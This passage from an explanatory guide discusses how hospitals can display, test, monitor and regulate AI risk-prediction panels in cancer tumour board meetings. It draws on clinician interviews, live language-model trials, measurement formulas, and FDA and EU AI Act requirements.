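After the last conference, 12 of the clinicians (ten surgeons and two oncologists) discussed the displays in group interviews and expressed two conflicting wishes.

Clinicians wanted to stay free to disagree with the model. One wanted the team to be able to ask, "Do we actually think this is a C-patient", and others said they would depart from the model knowing that the decision was high-risk. Several feared that this freedom would erode over time, and one pointed out that people who work with a system every day may become less likely to question it. Four conferences are too few to show whether that happens.

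The other wish was for more standard care. Participants said that a decision could depend on who attended, and that some surgeons prescribed preparation before surgery too readily and others too seldom. "We can't throw them out of the conference", one said, but a shared standard would at least commit them. Another thought that "old" surgeons would find it hard to ignore preparation once the conference had decided on it. These surgeons hoped the panel would give them influence over their peers, which is a different use of a visible prediction from the one the heart-pump designers had in mind.

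Many of the surgeons thought their own judgement was close to the model's and their colleagues' was further off, which can't be true of all of them. People who expect a tool to correct somebody else may welcome it in an interview and then resent it the first time it contradicts them in front of the team.

Some also hoped the display would take emotion, which one called "just noise", out of the discussion. The example was a colleague who felt sorry for a patient with a holiday home in Provence. Sympathy can lead a team to promise too much. But cancer teams seldom discuss what the patient wants, and a sympathetic remark may be their only hint of it. The chair could respond by asking what the patient hopes for.

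Clinicians rated the displays highly in the questionnaires. Two thirds of the 24 who replied preferred the overview with the risk group, and 19 saw little disadvantage in time or cost. In the interviews, however, several said that the model was the useful part and the overview was largely redundant. These ratings are probably the most favourable that a hospital could expect. Participants were generally those most interested in the tool, the interviewer had trained them to use it, and the patients were simulated, so a bad decision could not harm anyone.

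### What happened in live tumour boards

Two studies showed AI advice to boards that were deciding on real patients. Both used language models that recommend treatment, not models that predict risk, but the boards still had to decide what to do with an outside opinion.

Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, followed 17 patients at the university hospital in Mainz, Germany. Before the meeting, two small models produced recommendations on an ordinary laptop, so that no data left the hospital. The board discussed each case as usual, without knowing in advance which ones the models had processed. After deciding, it saw both models' recommendations and could revise its own.

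The board revised one of the 17 (6%, 95% interval 0% to 29%). One model had flagged an incidental finding on a scan that nobody had followed up, and the board added the follow-up examination. The board could verify the finding in the report, and the treatment stayed the same.

The number is low partly because the ethics committee allowed the board to change a recommendation only if a model had raised something the board had overlooked or misjudged. Finding the model's plan more convincing was not enough. This rule is a strict version of having the team commit first.

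Board members also filled in anonymous questionnaires, which showed more disagreement than the single revision suggests. For one model, members judged in 28 of 93 ratings (30%) that its output could improve the board's decision, and in 25 (27%) that it could endanger the patient. For the other, the shares were 23% and 17%. Several ratings came from the same case, so these figures don't mean that 30% of decisions needed changing. Some members evidently saw value in advice that the board did not adopt, but the study did not record whether they said so in the meeting.

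The boards had good grounds for overruling much of the advice. One model treated a tissue sample taken during an examination as an operation that had left tumour behind. In some cases the models ignored earlier radiotherapy that was in the documents. They put the board's preferred treatment first in only 35% and 41% of cases. Specialists could identify these mistakes immediately because a treatment plan comes with reasons they can test, whereas an estimate of "20 in 100" gives them much less to test.

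The other study, *Real-time integration of a large language model into multidisciplinary tumour boards* (Perez, De Alcantara Sousa and colleagues, 2026), found more change. It brought a language model's input into the live discussion of a general cancer board. Nikitaras and colleagues report that the input refined 10.3% of final recommendations and replaced 3.4%, or about three adjusted plans and one new one in a meeting of 30 patients. The total of 13.7% is almost the same as the 13.6% of decisions that the Indian board changed after seeing Watson for Oncology, though the two systems have little in common.

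These percentages measure the model's influence, but a changed plan can be worse than the original. They also don't show who prompted the change. The display supported the existing hierarchy if the lead surgeon raised most of the model's points, and weakened it if a trainee or nurse did. Sun Yat-Sen Memorial Hospital's *Large Language Models Assist in Tumor MDT*, a randomised trial with a planned 60 participants, is recruiting and may give better evidence on how such advice affects a board's decisions.

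### A procedure for handling a conflict

The evidence suggests that hospitals should have a set routine for handling conflicts between the prediction and the team, rather than rely on someone being willing to speak up. The routine below combines the findings on speaking order and commitment with what is known about how these meetings run, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Someone states a provisional plan.** The surgeon or oncologist gives it as "the plan so far".
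2. **A fixed reader reads the panel aloud.** The coordinator or specialist nurse reads the same lines in the same words for every patient, whether or not they fit the plan.
3. **The chair asks about the facts.** "Is anything behind this estimate wrong, out of date or missing?" The first answer comes from whoever knows the patient best.
4. **Others comment, and the person who proposed the plan answers last.** Trainees and nurses speak before the senior surgeon.
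5. **The chair states the final plan and the reason for it in one sentence.** The coordinator types it where the team can see it.

When someone reads the panel aloud for every patient, nobody has to challenge a colleague personally by raising a prediction that contradicts the plan. A nurse who reads "20 in 100, group D" after the surgeon has proposed an operation is doing a routine task, in the same tone as for the previous patient. The role would also give a regular turn to someone who rarely speaks in these meetings, and reading aloud helps people who joined by video or sit too far from the screen.

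Asking about the facts before asking for opinions makes it easier for quieter members to contribute, because saying "she had a transfusion on Monday" takes less courage than saying "I disagree". Asking about the facts first also checks for a stale or missing value, the most common harmless explanation for the disagreement, before the team starts to argue. If a value is wrong, someone should correct it and run the model again, because the team cannot guess how far the estimate would move.

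The senior surgeon speaks last to limit anchoring. This helps only partly, because the surgeon has often already proposed the plan. A team could therefore ask a different person to present the provisional plan each week.

If the team still disagrees after a few minutes, the chair can postpone the decision and name a person to find the missing fact. This usually delays a planned operation by a week, which may be too long for a patient whose tumour is bleeding.

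### Recording why the team overruled the prediction

If the senior surgeon records a short reason for overruling the prediction, others can examine it later, and a weak reason such as "that model always exaggerates" is easier to recognise. Choosing a reason from a menu takes seconds. Wu and colleagues list the reasons Dutch teams gave for departing from Oncoguide, a tool that follows clinical guidelines. For prostate cancer, these were a clinical trial (ten mentions), particular features of the tumour (four), other illnesses (three), age (one) and an outdated guideline (one). The review prints the same counts for colorectal cancer, which looks like a copying error, so the categories are more reliable than the numbers.

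A risk model needs a somewhat different list.

| Reason | Example | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or old data | The blood result dates from before a transfusion | Correct it and run the model again |
| A fact the model leaves out | The patient has an untreated infection | Say how it changes the risk |
| The treatment removes the cause of the risk | The tumour is causing the anaemia | Weigh the risk of waiting |
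| The patient's wishes | She accepts the danger for a chance of cure | Note who discussed it with her |
| A clinical trial | She qualifies for a trial of another treatment | Name the trial |
| Clinical judgement | The surgeon thinks she is fitter than the estimate suggests | Allow it, with the surgeon's grounds |

The table deliberately omits age, because whether a team can reasonably cite it against a prediction depends on the tool. A guideline tool may recommend chemotherapy without giving enough weight to the patient being 85, so her age is a reasonable objection. If a risk model already uses age, a team that adds "and she's 85" counts it twice. The same applies to other illnesses, so the team needs to know which facts the model includes.

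The list of reasons for overruling the model needs to keep "clinical judgement" as an option. Experienced clinicians notice things that they can't put into a category, and without this option they will pick a false reason to clear the screen. In AID-SIM-2, teams and the model chose different risk groups in about a fifth of decisions. At that rate, a team discussing 30 patients would record about six reasons, which would take a minute and a half in total at 15 seconds each.

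Clinicians worry more about the record of overruling a prediction than about the time it takes. Some of Mastrianni's participants feared legal consequences if they went against a recommendation, and the surgeons in AID-SIM-2 repeatedly said they had to be able to depart from the model without repercussions. The fear is reasonable. If a team operates despite a predicted 20% risk and the patient dies, her notes show that the team went ahead after a warning. If the team decides against operating because of the same figure and the cancer kills her two years later, nothing in her notes looks unusual. A clinician worried about being sued will therefore lean towards the prediction, even when it is wrong.

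Recording the team's reasons whether it follows or overrules the prediction would reduce that pull. When the prediction changes the plan, the coordinator should note the original plan and why the team gave it up. Giving up surgery would then need as much justification as going ahead. Leaving the prediction out of the notes would be a poor defence, since the slide may stay on file and everyone in the room saw it.

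Mastrianni and colleagues argue that if disagreeing with an AI carries a penalty, clinicians lose authority but keep all the responsibility. They want institutions to write down what authority and legal protection different team members have when a tool is in use, and to explain this during training. For a tumour board, the policy should at least make clear that the team may overrule the prediction, that recording a reason is normal practice, and that the nurse who reads the panel aloud is not answerable for what the team does about it. A hospital's lawyers should check the policy, because it cannot bind a court.

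The policy should also cover how managers may use the entries. The entries are useful for finding errors in the model's data and patients for whom it predicts poorly. If managers start to count how often each surgeon overrules the panel, surgeons will soon learn which reason attracts the fewest questions and enter that one every time.

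## Testing the display before and after it enters real meetings

Any hospital testing a prediction panel will face the same circular problem as the heart-pump study. Clinicians want a validated tool before they judge the display, but the display needs a working tool behind it. A mock-up saved the researchers months or even years of building, according to Yang, but it did not solve this problem. Developers more often test the model than how clinicians use it. In *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, Wilson, Natali and colleagues found comparatively few prospective studies of decision tools in real clinical settings.

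A hospital can avoid this problem by testing the model and the display separately. It can run the model on current patients with the output hidden, and test the display on past cases, where a bad decision can no longer harm the patient. It then combines the two only in a limited live trial.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility check in the meeting room | Whether people in every seat, and on video, can read the panel | Whether anyone would look at it during a case |
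| Simulated meetings with past patients | Whether people notice a layout, and how they react to right and wrong predictions | How they behave when the decision counts, or after months of use |
| Silent running | How accurate the model is in this hospital, and how often it conflicts with the team | Anything about the display, since nobody sees it |
| Limited live trial | Whether the team notices and uses the panel, and how much time it takes | Whether patients do better, unless the trial is very large |
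| Continued monitoring | Whether the model's accuracy or the team's own judgement is slipping | The cause, without further investigation |

### Checking the room

The legibility check takes less than an hour and needs no model. Someone shows a few sample slides under the room's usual lighting, and volunteers in the farthest seat, in the two end seats and on the video link write down the figures they see. The figures should differ from slide to slide, because people who know the tool can guess a blurred "20 in 100".

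The pass mark should be close to perfect, because if one reader in 20 misreads a figure, there is a 60% chance that at least one person in a room of 18 has the wrong number. This test can't show whether a busy team would look at the panel, because the volunteers are told to read it.

### Rehearsing with past patients

In a simulated meeting, clinicians discuss real past patients in their usual room and roles, as in AID-SIM-2. Ideally the patients come from another hospital, so that nobody remembers what happened to them. Simulated meetings can also run at a realistic pace. For a study by Dhiman and colleagues, a breast cancer team in Hull, England, recorded discussions of six cases it had seen before. The discussions took 18 minutes, or about three minutes per case, which is close to the pace of the filmed British meetings. The recordings were used to test speech transcription, and no prediction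 was displayed.

In simulated meetings, researchers can deliberately show wrong predictions, for instance by changing a 20% risk to 45%, which would be unethical with a current patient. They should tell participants that some predictions may be wrong, but not which ones. The model must not have been trained on the patients used in the simulation, or its unaltered predictions will look more accurate than they would in practice. If researchers are comparing two layouts, half the teams should start with each, so that practice does not favour the layout used second.

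Using past patients solves only part of the difficulty that the heart-pump clinicians had with invented ones. A surgeon in that study said that a very sick but highly motivated patient can do better than a less sick, less motivated one, and a slide does not capture motivation. Inviting a clinician who treated the patient and can answer questions without revealing the outcome would help.

Simulations also tend to contain too many difficult cases. If the prediction contradicts the team in every second case, people will quickly learn to look at it. Hiding two contradictions among 20 routine cases takes about an hour and gives a more realistic estimate of how many people would notice.

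### Silent running

Silent running means running the tool on live cases without showing its output to the people making decisions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent run of a model that predicted how long heart patients would stay at a London children's hospital. The model ran on 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024. The system stored each prediction where clinicians could not see it, and the researchers compared the predictions with the actual stays.

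On the morning of a team meeting, the software would make a prediction for each listed patient, and the coordinator would record the plans as usual. Comparing the predictions with the plans shows how often they would conflict. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends this kind of check for estimating how many alerts a tool would produce. The hospital also learns how often data arrive too late and how many patients fall outside the group the model covers. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* includes both checks.

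Permission is easier to get for silent running than for a live display. Staff in the British health service used silent running, which they called "shadow mode", for software that reads chest X-rays. Hospital managers could approve it as an evaluation of the service because it did not change anyone's care, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. The results helped staff choose settings and prepare the safety documents. The three heart-pump hospitals that refused to show predictions for current patients might have agreed to silent running.

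Checking calibration takes many patients and a long time. If a model correctly gives a group of patients an average risk of 20%, chance alone could still put the observed death rate between about 9% and 31% among 50 patients, or 14% and 26% among 200. At three such patients a week, a hospital needs 15 months to reach 200 and another year to learn what happened to the last of them. Running the model on the hospital's past patients is a quicker first step. Silent running can then check whether live data are as complete as the old records. Because silent running takes the longest, it makes sense to start it before the simulations.

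The hospital must also plan how to respond if a hidden prediction suggests that a patient is in danger, and keep anyone who has seen the predictions out of the discussion. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* describes a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that silent trials varied widely in terminology and reporting and that no formal guidance existed. A research collaboration called Project CANAIRI is writing guidance, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

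### A limited live trial

A live trial might involve one team for three or four months, with an observer in the room. The developer should not update the model during the trial, because results for one version may not hold for the next.

To learn what the panel changes, the hospital needs to compare meetings with and without it. It could randomly choose each week whether to show the panel. Randomizing by meeting is better than randomizing by patient, because a team that has just seen a prediction for one patient may ask for one for the next patient or try to imitate it. Some of the panel's influence will still carry over from week to week. In both kinds of meeting, the coordinator should record the provisional plan before any prediction appears.

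A trial of a few weeks mostly measures how people react to a new panel. A better test is whether they still look at it after it has agreed with them 50 times. The hospital should also set rules for stopping the trial early, for example if wrong predictions change two patients' plans for the worse.

A trial of this size cannot show whether patients live longer. The randomised trial of kidney-injury alerts found no benefit even with 6,030 patients.

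### Measuring noticing, acceptance and delay

The simplest way to measure whether people notice the prediction is to ask them to recall it. After a case ends and before the next begins, everyone writes down the risk shown on the display panel, or "did not see it". A second question about something else on the slide, such as the tumour stage, makes it less obvious that the panel is being tested. The test surprises people only the first time, since afterwards they will look at the panel in case someone asks again.

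If people choose from a list, some will guess correctly. With four risk groups and random guessing, a quarter of those who saw nothing would still be right. The correction is

noticed = (share correct − share expected by guessing) ÷ (1 − share expected by guessing)

so 60% correct answers would mean that about 47% of people had noticed. Asking for the exact figure makes guessing much harder.

Eye-tracking glasses record whether someone looked at the panel, but not whether they took it in. They are also impractical for a whole room, and in the intensive-care simulation the recordings were usable for only half the physicians. They would be most useful on the one or two people who lead the decision.

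Acceptance, the share of conflicts in which the team switched to the tool's plan, is a poor measure by itself. In the invented results below, each layout produced 40 conflicts, and the tool was right in 16 of them.

| | Switched when the tool was right | Switched when the tool was wrong | Switched overall | Net better plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout 1 | 12 of 16 | 6 of 24 | 18 of 40 (45%) | +6 |
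| Layout 2 | 8 of 16 | 10 of 24 | 18 of 40 (45%) | −2 |

Both layouts look equally persuasive, but one helps patients and the other harms them. Somebody therefore has to judge which plan was right. Two or three specialists from another hospital could do this using only the information available at the time, without knowing which plan was the team's.

The prediction may also shift people's opinions without changing the plan. Researchers who study advice measure this with the weight of advice:

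weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the surgeon puts the 74-year-old woman's risk of death at 10%, sees a prediction of 20%, and then revises the estimate to 14%. The weight is (14 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10) = 0.4, so the surgeon moved 40% of the way towards the prediction. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the prediction, 1 means they adopted it completely, and a negative weight means they moved away from it.

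A weight of 0.4 can be good or bad. Suppose another surgeon correctly puts the risk at 20%, sees a panel that wrongly shows 45%, and then revises the estimate to 30%. The weight is again 0.4, but the estimate has become worse. As with changes of plan, researchers have to average the weights separately for right and wrong predictions, which is easiest in simulations where they planted the errors.

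The formula gives unreliable weights when the first estimate is close to the advice. Someone who moves from 19% to 22% after seeing 20% gets a weight of 3, which means very little. Researchers should decide in advance to exclude cases where the gap is below about five percentage points. People also change their minds because of what colleagues say, so researchers need some cases without the display to measure how far discussion alone moves estimates.

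To measure delay, the coordinator can time each case and note whether the prediction agreed with the provisional plan. Disagreements are likely to arise in harder cases, which take longer anyway. Running the software silently before the display is introduced solves this, because it can record which cases would have produced a disagreement. The times for those cases can then be compared with the times for disagreements after the display is introduced.

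| Prediction and provisional plan | Silent running | Panel shown | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 2.4 min | 2.6 min | 0.2 min |
| Conflict | 3.6 min | 6.0 min | 2.4 min |

Someone who looked only at the live meetings would estimate that a conflict adds 3.4 minutes (6.0 − 2.6), which is a minute too high. In a meeting of 30 patients with five conflicts, the panel adds (25 × 0.2) + (5 × 2.4) = 17 minutes. The hospital should also count patients whom the team postponed or rushed at the end, because delays may not lengthen a meeting that has a fixed finishing time.

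### How many people a test needs

Suppose 60% of people notice the panel in its present layout, and the hospital wants to know whether a new layout raises this to 85%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power) and a 5% chance of finding one when none exists (the significance level). The number of viewers needed for each layout is then about

n = 7.85 × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.15] ÷ (0.85 − 0.60)² = 7.85 × 0.3675 ÷ 0.0625 ≈ 47

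where 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level.

This assumes that each viewer is independent of the others, but people in the same meeting share a screen, a chair and a discussion. If one person says "look at the risk", everybody looks. The intraclass correlation measures how alike people in the same group are, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (identical). With ten viewers per meeting and a correlation of 0.1, the number needed grows by a factor of

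1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

which gives 47 × 1.9 ≈ 90 viewers, or nine meetings per layout and 18 in all. The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Viewers per layout | Meetings per layout |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 85%, ten viewers per meeting, correlation 0.1 | 90 | 9 |
| The same, with 18 viewers per meeting | 127 | 8 |
| The same as the first row, with correlation 0.3 | 174 | 18 |
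| The same as the first row, but a rise only to 70% | 673 | 68 |

Bigger meetings hardly help, because each extra person adds little new information. With so few meetings, the formula also slightly underestimates the number needed, so it is wise to add one or two per layout.

The calculation counts each viewer once. If one team of ten meets nine times, the same ten people answer nine times each, and after the first week they expect the question. A proper comparison would need 18 teams, or fewer if each team tries both layouts. A study the size of AID-SIM-2, which had 28 clinicians, could detect only a very large difference in how often viewers notice the prediction.

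Changes of plan take even longer to measure, because useful disagreements are rare. To detect a rise in correct switching from 50% to 75%, a hospital needs about 55 useful disagreements per layout. The invented 30-patient meeting had 2.1, so this would take 27 meetings per layout, or more than a year of weekly meetings for both. A single hospital can test whether its team notices the panel, but it will probably have to pool results with other hospitals to test whether the panel improves decisions.

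### Monitoring for drift and growing dependence

A model can become less accurate as patients, treatments, laboratory methods or record systems change, which is called drift. Some signs appear within weeks, such as more patients without an estimate, a change in the average predicted risk, or more estimates that conflict with the team's judgement. Comparing predicted with actual deaths takes longer. If the model predicts 24 deaths among a year's patients and 33 occur, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one year in 20, so the gap justifies an investigation but does not prove drift.

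A model can appear to have drifted because the care it prompts is working. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 20% go into group D and receive the intensive care package, which lowers their actual death rate to 14%. The model now seems to overestimate their risk. If the developer retrains it on these records, it will predict 14% for similar patients, which puts them in group C. They will not receive the intensive package, and their death rate will rise again. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* warns about feedback loops of this kind. The hospital should record which package each patient received, so the developer can account for it.

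Dependence is harder to detect, because a team that agrees with the tool may be relying on it sensibly or may have stopped thinking independently. The provisional plans are the best evidence. If they become vague, or if outside reviewers rate them lower than those from the silent period, the team may be waiting for the panel instead of working out a plan itself. It is also a warning if the team overrules the model much less often, say in 5% of cases instead of 20%, when the model has not improved.

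The hospital could hide the panel in one meeting out of ten and have reviewers compare the plans made there with plans made before the panel was introduced. If the panel has proved useful, hiding it when current patients are discussed is hard to justify, and a yearly simulation using past patients' cases would be better.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many calls for clear ownership of models and for plans to retire them, but little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor or withdraw them. At a minimum, one named person should review the figures every few months and have the authority to take the panel off the slide.

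### The rules in force

In the United States, some decision-support software does not count as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, final but non-binding guidance issued in January 2026. To qualify, the software must work from ordinary medical information and not analyse images or continuous signals. It must also support a clinician's judgement without replacing it, and let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendation.

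One of FDA's examples resembles a surgical risk panel. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, if the software uses patient characteristics and published evidence and clinicians review its output while planning. The same software would remain a regulated device if it used medical images. A model trained on a hospital's unpublished records matches the example less closely, so its developer should ask the agency.

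So that clinicians can review the basis for a prediction, the FDA recommends describing in plain language the intended patients, the inputs, the data used to develop the model, and the model's test results. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data and present the most important information first, with more detail available. Some developers may need usability tests to show that clinicians can follow the output.

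FDA does not accept that clinicians can review the basis of a time-critical recommendation. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, notes that the agency still has not defined "time-critical". Planned cancer surgery is not an emergency, but FDA's concern is that clinicians lack time to check the recommendation, and a team with two and a half minutes per patient may lack it too. A hospital can ease that concern by sending the team a description of the model and each patient's inputs before the meeting, without the prediction.

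Manufacturers of medical devices generally follow IEC 62366-1 (IEC, 2015, amended 2020), an international usability standard. It describes a process for analysing, designing and evaluating a device's usability as it affects safety, including the mistakes people make in normal use. Misreading a 20% risk of death as a 20% chance of survival would be such a mistake. A hospital that copies the output into its own slide template has changed the display the manufacturer tested, and should test the new version. Guidance on applying the standard to AI devices is at an early stage, since the project listed in DIN's *Guidance on the application of usability engineering to medical devices* began only in August 2026.

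DECIDE-AI is a checklist for reporting early live trials of AI decision support. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups helped to develop it, and it concentrates on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* describes its 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones, which include the intended users and the tool's place in the care pathway. Following the checklist does not ensure that the display is useful. For larger trials, SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol and CONSORT-AI the final report, including how people used the AI and an analysis of its errors.

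The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems. Most decision-support devices fall into that group because European device law requires an outside body to assess them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. Under the current human-oversight requirements, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the manufacturer must supply the system so that the people overseeing it have five abilities, which a hospital could test in a simulation.

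| What overseers must be able to do | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits | Ask members which patients the model does not cover |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Count how often they follow planted errors |
| Interpret the output correctly | Ask them to explain "20 in 100" in their own words |
| Disregard or override it | Check that the team can record a different plan without obstruction |
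| Stop the system | Time how long it takes to remove the panel from every slide |

The tests are suggestions, not requirements of the Act. Hospitals that use such a system have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must also keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for a panel that forecasts death within a year, because the hospital needs the original predictions when the outcomes are known.

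These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The 2028 date will usually apply to a prediction panel. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

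The requirements may change again before 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI and applying the AI Act only to a limited extent. A hospital signing a multi-year contract now should get the supplier's written agreement to meet whichever rules apply and to hand over the logs if the contract ends.
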